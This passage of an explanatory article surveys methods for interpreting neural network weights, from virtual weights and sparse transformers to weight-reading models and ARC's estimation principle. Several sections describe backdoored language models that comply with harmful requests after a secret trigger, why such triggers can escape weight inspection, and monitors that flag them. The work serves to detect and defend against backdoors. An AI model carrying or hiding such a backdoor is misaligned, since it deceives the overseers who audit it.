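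Real models have more dimensions, so random directions overlap less. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B typically have a dot product of about 0.02, but the model has so many pairs of features that some unrelated pairs will overlap much more.

### Labelling features from their weights

*Circuit Insights* uses virtual weights to label transcoder features automatically. Its method, WeightLens, goes through a model from the first layer to the last and follows three steps for each feature:

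1. Multiply the feature's encoder row by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, and keep the tokens that score at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations above the average, depending on the model.
2. Calculate the virtual weights from all features in earlier layers, keep those at least 3 standard deviations above the average, and add the tokens in those features' labels to the candidates.
3. Run each candidate token through the model by itself, and keep only the tokens that activate the feature.

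The remaining tokens, reduced to their dictionary forms, make up the label. The method needs no collection of text and no second language model to write the labels. But its last step runs the network, so it isn't purely introspective.

That step is hard to skip. A Gemma-2-2B transcoder has about 16,000 features per layer, and if their virtual weights followed a normal distribution, about 22 would pass the threshold in step 2 by chance. Later labels draw on earlier ones, so these errors would accumulate.

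For example, a feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B activates on the word "all", but the tokens with the strongest direct connections to it are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activate it. The feature has a very strong virtual weight from a feature in layer 18, whose strongest tokens are "All", "all" and "ALL", so WeightLens can find the right label through the earlier feature. An attribution graph for the prompt "The team completed all" contains the same connection between the two features.

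For Gemma-2-2B, *Circuit Insights* compares the labels of about 250 features per layer with labels that a language model wrote from text that strongly activates those features. Both scores in the table range from 0 to 1. Clarity measures whether a language model can use the label to write text that activates the feature. Purity measures how exclusively the feature fires on text that matches the label.

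| Layer | Clarity, WeightLens | Clarity, activation-based | Purity, WeightLens | Purity, activation-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 18 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 25 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.65 |

WeightLens had higher clarity and lower purity in all ten layers tested. Its labels name tokens that activate the feature, but they often leave out other things that activate it. For example, a feature in layer 3 fires on Python code that draws plots. It has a strong virtual weight from an earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted", but neither word activates it in isolation, so WeightLens discards both. WeightLens keeps "receptor", which activates the feature but is only a small part of what the feature responds to.

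WeightLens also leaves most features without a label in two of the three models. It found at least one valid token for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma and Llama, the share is lowest in the middle layers, where many features depend on context. Activation-based labels also did poorly on the features that WeightLens couldn't label, so these features may be hard for any method that produces short descriptions.

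More data still helped more than the weights did. *Circuit Insights* also tests a method that traces which words caused a feature to fire and shows only those words to a labelling model. With 24 million tokens of text, adding the WeightLens tokens raised clarity in nine of ten layers. But using about 100 times as much text and sampling only the strongest activations gave higher clarity in all ten layers without WeightLens. Whichever method produced the label, changing a single feature hardly ever changed the model's output as its label suggested.

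### Interference weights in a trained model

The example was constructed so that the semicolon was interference. In a trained model, researchers have to work out which virtual weights do anything useful. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured this for a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They trained a transcoder with 4,096 features on about 1.6 billion activation vectors, then calculated every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and outputs. This gave 331 million virtual weights, over 100 times the number of ordinary weights in the model.

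The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" is to "utions", which would produce "ACETYLCHOLINutions", even though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set. This example involves only tokens and doesn't depend on the transcoder, so a poor choice of features can't explain the large weight.

Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the model's predictions. For a weight w that leads directly to an output token, it is

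effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

where s is the activation of the source and p is the probability the model gives to that token. This explains how a large weight can do very little. With s = 1, a weight of 2 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 scores 0.0002, while a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.2 scores 0.08, or 400 times as much. The effectiveness of the weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN".

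Helpfulness is the average increase in the model's loss when the researchers remove the weight. For the same kind of weight, the change on a single prediction is

log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw)))

plus sw if the token is the correct one. When w is positive, the logarithm is negative. Since "utions" is never correct after "IN", removing this weight can only lower the loss, which makes it harmful.

The size of a virtual weight did not reliably indicate how helpful it was. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights lead to parts of Chinese characters and are very helpful. For a feature that responds to the ends of French words, the largest weights lead to Arabic script and are ineffective or harmful. Sorting by effectiveness usually brings helpful weights to the top, along with some harmful ones. In a sample of 1,111 weights from across the model, the most helpful weight of each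 type was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

Reading one path at a time can also mislead. One feature fires on line breaks in computer code, but its strongest positive direct-path weights come from positions in the text, and the weight from the line-break token is small. The position weights hardly matter, because nearly opposite contributions through attention cancel them out. The feature's main input comes through attention to earlier words typical of code. Other whitespace tokens receive similar input, but their strong negative weights keep the feature from firing. The researchers worked this out by comparing the inputs from different paths on real text.

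They also tried to remove the interference and read what was left. Deleting the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.38, and deleting 85% raised it by 0.07. But the remaining 15% is about 50 million weights, and the original model had only 2.9 million. In a separate random sample, 47.6% of virtual weights were helpful on average, but a small minority provided most of the benefit. The researchers estimate that keeping 2.4% of the weights, about 8 million, would preserve 90% of the benefit, assuming that removing many weights together has no additional effects. They conclude that finding better features would help more than finding a better way to score the weights.

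Both scores require running the model on a lot of text. The effectiveness scores used 537 million tokens, and the helpfulness estimates for the sampled weights used a billion. The text is needed because whether a weight is interference depends on which inputs occur. If "INutions" were a common ending, the weight would be useful. The same dependence is a problem for anyone looking for a backdoor. Connections that matter only when a secret trigger appears would have almost no effect on text without the trigger, so a researcher who removed ineffective weights from a description of the model might also remove the backdoor from the description, while it remained in the model.

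### Training models with mostly zero weights

Another approach is to train a model whose weights are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which almost all weights are zero. In one of their models, which completes Python code, about 99% of the weights are zero. A neuron in GPT-2 small takes 768 numbers as input from the residual stream, but one neuron in this sparse model has only nine non-zero input weights, so a person can look at each of them.

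According to Turner and colleagues, Gao and colleagues found that making a model's weights sparser makes it easier to interpret but less capable, and that this tradeoff improves in larger models. Drori repeated the work in 2026 and found that pruning a sparse model can produce small circuits that are easy to interpret but unfaithful to what the model computes.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether someone could describe what single weights are for. They set one weight to zero, ran the model on a body of text, and found where its predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short programs that tried to pick out those places. To test a program, the researchers switched the weight off everywhere except where the program returned "true", and calculated

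recovery = 1 − (L_program − L) / (L_off − L)

where L is the model's normal loss, L_off is the loss with the weight off everywhere, and L_program is the loss with the weight on only in the chosen places. If these are 2.3400, 2.3404 and 2.3401, recovery is 75%. They also did the reverse, switching the weight on only where the program returned "false". A weight counted as interpretable if recovery was at least 75%, the reverse test recovered no more than 25%, and the program chose no more than half of all positions.

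For example, one weight in the Python model matters when the current word is "import" or "from". Recovery was 100% for that description and 0% in the reverse test.

The researchers tested the descriptions on new text, then more strictly on ten further samples. The table shows the share of non-zero weights that passed.

| Model | Text used to write the description | New text | Stricter test on ten samples |
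|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model (Python) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model (simple stories) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model (simple stories) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense, general text) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026), a conference abstract for the same line of work, gives ranges of 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which match the middle column. The gap between sparse and dense models is convincing because it also held when four different language models wrote the descriptions. The percentages are less certain, since changing the language model that wrote the descriptions shifted them by up to 30 points.

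Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that describing when a weight matters doesn't explain what it does in those cases. Their programs also use only nearby words, so they would miss a weight that depends on meaning. Although they study individual weights, all their evidence comes from running the model. Trying 100 descriptions of one weight can take 200 runs through the text, and a sparse model has tens of thousands of non-zero weights.

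The results can still be more detailed than a neuron's label. For example, the neuron with nine input weights fires on numbers, but its individual weights respond to different cases, such as numbers with one, two or three digits.

### Splitting weights into simpler parts

Parameter decomposition splits an existing model's weights into a sum of simpler components, each meant to correspond to one piece of the computation. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025, aims for components that add up to the original weights, with only a few active on any one input and each as simple as possible.

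A small matrix shows the idea:

[2 1; 1 2] = 1.5 × [1 1; 1 1] + 0.5 × [1 −1; −1 1]

(The semicolons separate rows.) The right-hand component outputs zero on the input (1, 1), and the left-hand component outputs zero on (1, −1). If the data consist only of multiples of these two inputs, we need only one component for each input.

But the same matrix also splits into its columns:

[2 1; 1 2] = [2 0; 1 0] + [0 1; 0 2]

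This is the better choice if the inputs are always multiples of (1, 0) or (0, 1). The weights are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the weights alone which decomposition is right. The method therefore needs inputs as well as weights, even though it produces a description of the weights.

Stochastic parameter decomposition, from Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), uses only components that each read one direction and write one direction, like the four above. It estimates each component's importance by removing components at random. Turner and colleagues describe it as more scalable and robust, and mention follow-up work that extended it to small transformers, including GPT-2. They expect interference here too, because components in different layers also pass information through the residual stream.

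Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also raise the concern that a learned decomposition may reflect its own training objective rather than the model's computation. Sparse dictionaries have the same weakness. Working directly with the weights of a sparse model avoids this problem, but is possible only for models trained to be sparse.

### The case for single neurons

Transcoders and parameter decompositions would be less necessary if ordinary neurons were already good units of analysis. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that they mostly are. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and was one of the researchers who used GPT-4 to label GPT-2's neurons in 2023. Only about 1.7% of those neurons appeared interpretable by the most generous measure.

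In modern language models, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so Cammarata treats its two signs, or "poles", separately. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns that these figures depend on how strong an activation must be to count, and on what counts as one job.

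Cammarata argues that neurons that seem to have several jobs grow by branching out from related cases. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its jobs were unrelated. He also re-examined InceptionV1, an image classifier that supplied some of the early evidence for superposition. In a well-known circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into neurons for dogs so that later layers could recover it, but he found that no later neuron reads that combination. After he changed the architecture but not the size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

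Other work from 2026 supports parts of this view:

- Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits built from MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features.
- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that it had selected for each token, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. With a description of a neuron, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether it would fire on a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which is easier than telling apart close cases.
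- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

The Anthropic study is the most relevant to reading weights because it examines what a neuron writes as well as what makes it fire. An active neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, and that vector is a column of the model's weights. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes "John", which explains an input pattern that otherwise looks arbitrary. An automatic description based on the neuron's activations doesn't mention the name. Shone and Dunlap also report that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across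 most layers.

To translate a neuron's output vector into words, they use the J-lens, a technique from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. As Elie explains in *J-space, open models*, it measures how a small change in one layer affects the final layer, averages this over many prompts, and multiplies by the output weights. In the notation for virtual weights, the score for a token is

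uᵀ J d

where d is the neuron's output vector, u is the token's row in the output matrix, and J replaces the product of intermediate matrices. Both u and d come from fixed weights, but J comes from running the model.

If neurons are good units of analysis, researchers can calculate virtual weights between them from the model's existing weights, without training a transcoder. They multiply one neuron's output column by a later neuron's input row. GPT-2 small has about 620 million of these direct connections between neurons in different MLP layers. In many newer models, each neuron multiplies two values computed from its input, so one virtual weight per connection isn't enough to describe what makes it fire.

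Cleaner neurons wouldn't eliminate interference weights. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons that all write to a 768-dimensional residual stream, so their directions must overlap even if every neuron has exactly one job. Turner and colleagues make this point about any set of features, however good. A neuron may also be easy to describe even when its individual weights aren't. A neuron in a dense model sums hundreds of inputs, and each may have too small an effect to describe. This would fit the very low pass rate for single weights in Pythia-70m.

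The number of neurons to read may also grow with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose about twentyfold.

Other researchers doubt that the essay changes much. According to a 2026 report by the news site Newsroom America, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and ARC's Jacob Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton could be right even if most neurons have a clear label, because a list of labels doesn't explain how the neurons work together to produce an answer. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's own technology chief,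 Dan Balsam, describes MLP layers as fairly tractable already but expects attention to need parameter decomposition.

Neurons are also convenient for comparing two versions of a model, because fine-tuning changes the weights but keeps the same neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original and uses the differences to look for behaviour that fine-tuning added, including planted backdoors. An auditor can make this comparison without knowing what triggers a backdoor, although the paper also uses recorded activations to work out what the neurons mean.

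## Training a second model to read weights

Researchers can train a second model to predict a network's properties from its weights, instead of interpreting the weights by hand. They train it on many networks whose properties they already know. This is an introspective method because the trained model makes its predictions without running the network, although researchers usually have to run the example networks to measure their properties.

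### Predicting accuracy

In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) trained about 120,000 small image classifiers and tried to predict each one's accuracy. Each network had the same architecture, with 4,970 weights, but they differed in training settings, such as the learning rate, and in which of four image datasets they learned from. For each of the four layers, the researchers calculated the mean, the variance and five percentiles (including the minimum and maximum) of the weights, and did the same for the biases, which are constants the layer adds. This gave 56 numbers per network. They then trained a predictor built from decision trees on these numbers for half of the networks from one dataset and tested it on the other half.

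They scored it by

R² = 1 − (predictor's mean squared error) / (mean squared error of the best constant guess)

For classifiers of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, the accuracy predictions had an R² of 0.984, so the typical error was about an eighth of the standard deviation in accuracy.

The choice of networks probably made predicting accuracy easier than it sounds. The researchers drew training settings at random and included networks that learned nothing, so the most common accuracy was about 10%, which is chance for ten classes. The best network reached only 56%, and much of the task was to tell networks that had learned something from those that hadn't. Predictors could also rank networks trained on other datasets, and even much larger ones, but a ranking doesn't show how accurate each network is. The researchers expected that testing a network on spare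 images would be a very strong competitor to predicting its accuracy from its weights, and they hoped instead to learn about training.

Later reader models take the weights themselves as input instead of summary statistics. Many treat a network as a graph, with neurons as points and weights as the lines between them, so that reordering the neurons makes no difference. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2026) reports that all but one of the earlier methods that respect this structure had handled networks with at most tens of thousands of weights. Its method merges neurons into layers and layers into blocks, which lets it read image networks with up to 86 million weights. The tasks include predicting how well a network generalises and detecting backdoors, but the output is still a number or a yes-or-no label.

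### Weight Oracles

Kabra and colleagues wanted a reader that could answer questions in words. They used Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open language model, to read one-layer transformers that sort four-token sequences into ten classes. Each transformer has about 2,000 weights, not counting the token embeddings, which the reader isn't given.

The language model here normally receives each token as a vector of 2,048 numbers, but a row of the small network's weights has only 8 or 16. A trained linear layer therefore expands each row to 2,048 numbers and adds a vector that identifies the matrix it came from. The language model can then process the rows as if they were tokens.

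In the first part of the project, the model learned to carry out a small network's forward pass. Training had four stages:

1. Given a random matrix W and vector h, say which entry of Wh is the largest.
2. Calculate every entry of Wh.
3. Calculate the three products that an attention head uses, and keep its matrices apart.
4. Work with the weights of real trained networks, with new ones at every step so that the model couldn't memorise them.

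Accuracy on the basic multiplication task stayed near 10% for about 2,000 training steps, then jumped to about 92%. Without the vectors that identify each matrix, the model never learned the task.

The model could not chain several operations together. When it had to calculate a whole MLP block at once, its accuracy stopped improving at 45%. Because the block adds its result to its input h, a classifier can reach 45.1% accuracy using h alone, without the weights, and the model had learned this shortcut. The researchers then split each run of the small network into five calls to the language model, one for each matrix multiplication. Ordinary code did the rest, including the non-linear functions, normalisation and additions. With this split, accuracy was 99.0% on networks the model had not been trained on.

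Code could have done the five multiplications exactly. The result shows that a language model can use weights as input, but it doesn't give us a better way to find out what a network does.

The second part, question answering, is more relevant to safety. The model learned to answer 17 questions, such as whether a network has dead neurons or an unusually strong path through its attention layer. The training set had about 4,400 networks, many with deliberate defects. None had a backdoor, but some had a shortcut by which one particular token led to one class. Such a shortcut is fairly close to a backdoor, so the test was closer to the training data than it might seem.

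To test the reader, the researchers combined its answers to 13 questions into one suspicion score for each of 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random backdoored network scores higher than a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On the standard kind of backdoor, the reader averaged 0.93 over five runs. At one threshold, it flagged 94% of the backdoored networks and 20% of the clean ones.

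A 20% false-alarm rate is too high for routine screening. If one network in a hundred had a backdoor, screening 10,000 networks would catch 94 of the 100 with backdoors but also flag 1,980 without them, so fewer than 5% of the flagged networks would have a backdoor.

The overall AUROC fell to 0.81 on a mixture of four kinds of backdoor. The table compares the reader with a hand-made statistic based on the size and pattern of the attention weights.

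| Kind of backdoor | Language model | Hand-made statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the first position | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| The same, trained to look normal to simple detectors | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| The same, but much fainter and less reliable | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Trigger in the last position, mostly bypassing attention | 0.74 | 0.52 |

The language model was more consistent, but it seems to rely largely on simple properties of the weights. A linear probe on its early layers reached 0.88. Starting from the model that had learned to calculate outputs helped with the standard backdoor (0.97) but reduced the overall score to 0.73. Kabra and colleagues didn't test whether a much smaller detector, trained on the same networks, would do as well. They expect their input method to become impractical beyond a few million weights.

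### Language models without special training

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra could read small networks' weights with no special training. Several groups tested the claim within weeks, some with other models.

Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers, about 125,000 per network, and asked what the networks had learned to recognise. The model had to answer in one reply, with no tools. It was good at local arithmetic, and worked out, for example, that some networks had been trained for only about three steps. These networks keep running averages that start at 1 and retain 90% of their old value at each step, and many of the stored values were near 0.9³ = 0.729.

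Opus was much worse at interpreting the numbers. It correctly identified classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and found that their outputs formed two groups, which correspond to vehicles and animals. When Ahmed renumbered the outputs, Opus found the same two groups in their new positions but named the classes in the usual CIFAR-10 order, and was wrong about all nine pairs it interpreted. It also attributed all three fast-food classifiers to CIFAR-10. For a satellite-image classifier that was 99.57% accurate, it described animal photos and labelled the output for trees "frog". Most of these tests were single runs, but the renumbering result is hard to explain if Opus was following features through the network.

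In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the MIT test with networks that play simple games on a 10×10 grid. Astra and Opus each named the game in 12 out of 12 attempts, but did no better than chance when the weights were shuffled. However, the prompt specified which inputs stood for the player, rewards and obstacles, so the first layer was close to a map of the board. On three new games, Astra recovered the layout but mostly missed the rules. It identified Whac-A-Mole from the nine holes, but wrongly inferred that the player collected moles by stepping on them.

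In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) removed the map by using networks that read the 128 bytes of an Atari console's memory. Opus named the game in 14 of 20 attempts. It found the most important bytes from the weights but often relied on remembered lists of what each byte stores. It had no list that fitted Ms. Pac-Man and failed all five times. In another test, Kundu padded four control networks to a common size that happened to match the game LunarLander, and Opus answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts.

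Other tests suggest that unaided reading gets harder with less familiar data and larger networks. In *Mixed Signals* (2026), no model could tell what networks for brain and heart recordings had learned to do. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites work by Liu and Yang in which Astra was reliable on networks with 353 weights but less reliable on those with 3,457.

Tools help with some questions. When Opus could run calculations on the weights of small language models but could not run the models themselves, it included the main copying head in its answer in all 15 attempts. It did this by multiplying attention matrices, much as Elhage and colleagues had. It also said in every attempt that the training text was English, but was right in only five.

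The most complete success was with a Breakout-playing network whose weights Astra had written directly. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero. Opus and Astra separately translated the network into Python without running it, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions that Goworek and colleagues tested. Training usually produces networks that use nearly all their weights, so we can't infer much about ordinary networks from this result.

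The same team gave Astra pairs of language models, each with 190 million weights. They had trained one model in each pair to write gibberish after a trigger. Astra could read the models' files but not run any code. It picked the poisoned model in all 10 attempts when the team mixed the poisoned data in throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when they added it at the end. Random guessing would get 7 or more right about one time in six. Astra never found the trigger or described the behaviour. In the successful cases, it noticed that some rare tokens had trained embeddings in only one of the models, and mistook those tokens for the trigger. The gibberish in the training data had probably trained those embeddings.

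### What fine-tuning changed

Most of a fine-tuned model's weights reflect its original training. If the original model is available, a researcher can subtract its weights and study only the change:

ΔW = W_after − W_before

For an activation a, fine-tuning changes the layer's output by ΔW a. A standard method, singular value decomposition, splits the change into simple parts, starting with the largest:

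ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures the activation a along one direction, v, and adds σ(v · a) times another direction, u. Suppose fine-tuning taught a model to obey harmful requests that contain a secret phrase. The phrase might produce activations along v, and u might make the model comply. If σ is 3, the part adds 6u when the activation has a component of 2 along v, and 0.03u for an ordinary activation with a component of 0.01. A researcher can find both directions without knowing the phrase, but still has to work out what they mean.

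In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe in words how fine-tuning had changed them. They made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of a model, each of which brought up a particular topic only when a message began with a secret code. They then trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, on 4,660 of these versions. With the adapter added, a fine-tuned model should correctly answer "What topic were you trained on?" even without the code.

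For one model, Qwen3-4B, the adapter's answers on 100 versions held back for testing averaged 4.76 on a 5-point scale of similarity to the true topic. Answers to the same question without the adapter averaged 1.21, and a method that guessed the topic from 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter did almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character, which had not appeared in its training. A second adapter, trained on models that had learned a news story, scored 4.22 at stating the headline. But each adapter was close to useless on the other's task, scoring 1.25 and 1.22.

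The altered model has to run to answer the question, so this method doesn't rely only on reading weights. Goel and colleagues leave open whether the adapter responds to the changed weights or to the activations those weights produce.

An adapter trained to report the secret code instead of the topic scored 0 out of 100 on each of five models. The researchers suggest that a trigger like this code may be harder to find than a topic. They compare it to a program that prints "yes" only if a scrambled version of the input matches a stored value. Anyone reading the program can see that it might print "yes", but can't easily work out which input would make it do so. In theory, a model can also have hidden behaviours that no efficient inspection of its weights can find.

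### Using the change to monitor a model

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the weight change to decide what to record while the model runs, rather than trying to describe the change in advance. They take the 20 largest parts of the change in each layer's attention output matrix and the 20 largest in its MLP output matrix, which gives 40 directions u per layer. During ordinary conversations, a program measures how closely each activation lines up with each direction and records the highest and lowest values so far. It flags any conversation that produces a value outside this range, then widens the range to include that value.

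False alarms become rarer as conversations accumulate. If conversations arrive in random order, the nth has at most about a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low on any one direction. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls below 1% only after about 256,000 conversations. The actual rate can be lower because one odd conversation may set several records at once.

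The method was tested on backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, and on models whose developers had tried to make them forget a subject.

| What fine-tuning did | Relevant conversations flagged | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|
| Added a backdoor by training a small adapter | 100% for four triggers, 67% for a fifth | 0.2–0.4% |
| Added a backdoor by training all the weights | 93–100% | About 0.6% |
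| Added a backdoor through poisoned human feedback | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Removed knowledge of a subject | 36–95% | 0.7–1.8% |

The 67% result shows how much the method depends on the conversations it counts as normal. Zhong and Raghunathan think this happened because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", also occurred in the ordinary chats. Detection was much better with different trigger words.

The weights were still very useful for choosing what to record. On five models with poisoned feedback, the monitor caught 98.7–100% of triggered conversations with a false alarm rate under 2%. A comparison method that used only the size of the difference between the two models' activations caught 11.5–97.4%. But the monitor can't detect a backdoor until somebody uses it, and it needs the original model. Applying the same decomposition to the fine-tuned weights alone gave detection that ranged from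 perfect to almost random.

### Trusting the reader

A trained reader is itself a network, and researchers test it on a sample of other networks, which take more work to make than inputs. With 50 backdoored networks in a test, a detection rate of 94% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, even if future backdoors are made the same way. An attacker can use a different method, and a reader can do badly on unfamiliar changes, as the two adapters did when they swapped tasks.

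The reader model also gives an answer without explaining the mechanism behind it. ARC's account of its ten-weight network explains where the errors occur, and anyone can check the calculation. A Weight Oracle's answer that a network has no shortcut comes with no such calculation. To get one, a researcher would have to interpret the three-billion-weight language model that gave the answer.

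## Calculating a network's average behaviour from its weights

ARC's researchers calculated the ten-weight network's error rate by hand, which nobody could do for a network with a billion weights. ARC wants a program to do it instead. The program's reasoning could be as long as the network and just as unreadable, provided the answer is accurate. The task is to estimate

E[M(x)]

which is the average of a network's output M(x) over random inputs x.

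M can include a detector that scores the network's answers. If the detector returns 1 for a catastrophic answer and 0 for any other, M's average output is the probability of a catastrophic answer. ARC hopes to search for kinds of input on which this probability is high and train the network to lower it. Sampling can't guide this training when catastrophic answers are too rare to show up in the runs.

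### Three one-in-a-million conditions

ARC gives an example of how much structure can help. Suppose the detector returns 1 only when three conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. If we can tell from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Sampling the whole event would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Sampling each of the three conditions separately would take about a million runs per condition, or three million in total, and knowing how the conditions work could reduce that number further.

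Three million runs would give only a rough answer, since a one-in-a-million condition has a 37% chance of never occurring in a million runs. A hundred million runs per condition would measure each rate to within about 10%, and that is still far fewer than 10¹⁸ runs.

The estimate also depends heavily on the conditions being independent. If they coincided once in a billion inputs, the true probability would be a billion times the estimate, and three million runs would almost certainly not reveal the mistake. The evidence for independence therefore has to come from the network's structure and from what we know about the inputs.

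### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that calculation can always do at least as well as sampling if it has the right explanation of the network. It calls this the matching sampling principle. For every architecture, there should be an estimator G that works for any weights θ, given a short explanation π of those weights. Sampling with 1/ε² runs has an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. The estimator has to match this:

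(G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M_θ(x)]

Up to constant factors, it may take no longer than the 1/ε² runs would, and π may be no longer than θ.

This version has a loophole, because π could simply state the answer. If the average is 0.42, then "0.42" is a very short explanation that meets every condition so far. ARC closes the loophole by splitting the input into two parts, c and x. The explanation comes first, then a random c, and the estimator has to find the average over x for that c:

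E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

Even if c is only 100 bits long, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible answers, far too many to list in π. The estimator only has to be accurate on average over c, because a particular c might encode a complicated program that π couldn't have explained in advance.

ARC also requires the estimator to be mechanistic. Without this condition the principle would be trivial, because ordinary sampling already meets the others. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", only its informal rule against assuming that unchecked inputs behave like checked ones. The rule also covers anything a program builds out of the network's parts, though the estimator may still choose at random which inputs to check. The rule can guide research, but nobody can prove or refute the full principle until someone formally defines "mechanistic".

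ARC defends the principle by arguing that if an average differs from a simple prediction by more than chance, there must be a reason, and an estimator can use that reason. ARC's circuit outputs "yes" 49% of the time instead of the expected 50%, possibly because some gates share inputs. For example, a rough calculation gives (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) a probability of ¼ × ¼ = 1/16. The true probability is 1/8 because x₂ appears twice, a fact that an explanation can include.

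Alternatively, the output may depend on only 10 of the circuit's 100 input bits and be "yes" for 49% of their 1,024 combinations, with no deeper reason for that percentage. Even so, an estimator that identifies those 10 bits can check all 1,024 combinations instead of making about 10,000 random runs.

If there is time to check only 512 combinations, the estimator can assume that half of the others give "yes". Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random runs. Because the advantage can be this small, ARC claims only that calculation can match sampling in general. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks, which have more structure to use.

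The principle is a bold conjecture. It implies, for example, that a program could use the rules of chess and two chess networks' strategies to estimate how often one beats the other, as accurately as playing the games would. Practical use also requires finding the explanation, π, so ARC has a second version of the principle, in which another program monitors the network's training and builds π in about the time the training takes.

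### The average of one neuron

For a single neuron, the calculation is short. Suppose the neuron has weights 3 and 4, and its two inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Before the ReLU, the neuron's value is

z = 3x₁ + 4x₂

The variance of z is 3² + 4² = 25, so its standard deviation σ is 5. A weighted sum of independent normal variables is also normal, so we know the whole distribution of z.

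The ReLU keeps the positive half of this distribution and turns the rest into zeros. The average distance of z from zero is σ√(2/π), and the positive half contributes half of that. The neuron's mean output is therefore

σ/√(2π) = 5/√(2π) ≈ 1.995

Sampling could also estimate the average output, 1.995, but slowly. The average of the squared output is 25/2 = 12.5, so the variance is 12.5 − 1.995² ≈ 8.52. To get a standard error of 0.01, we would need 8.52/0.01², or about 85,000 runs.

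A similar formula works when z has a mean μ other than zero:

μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability of a value below the given point.

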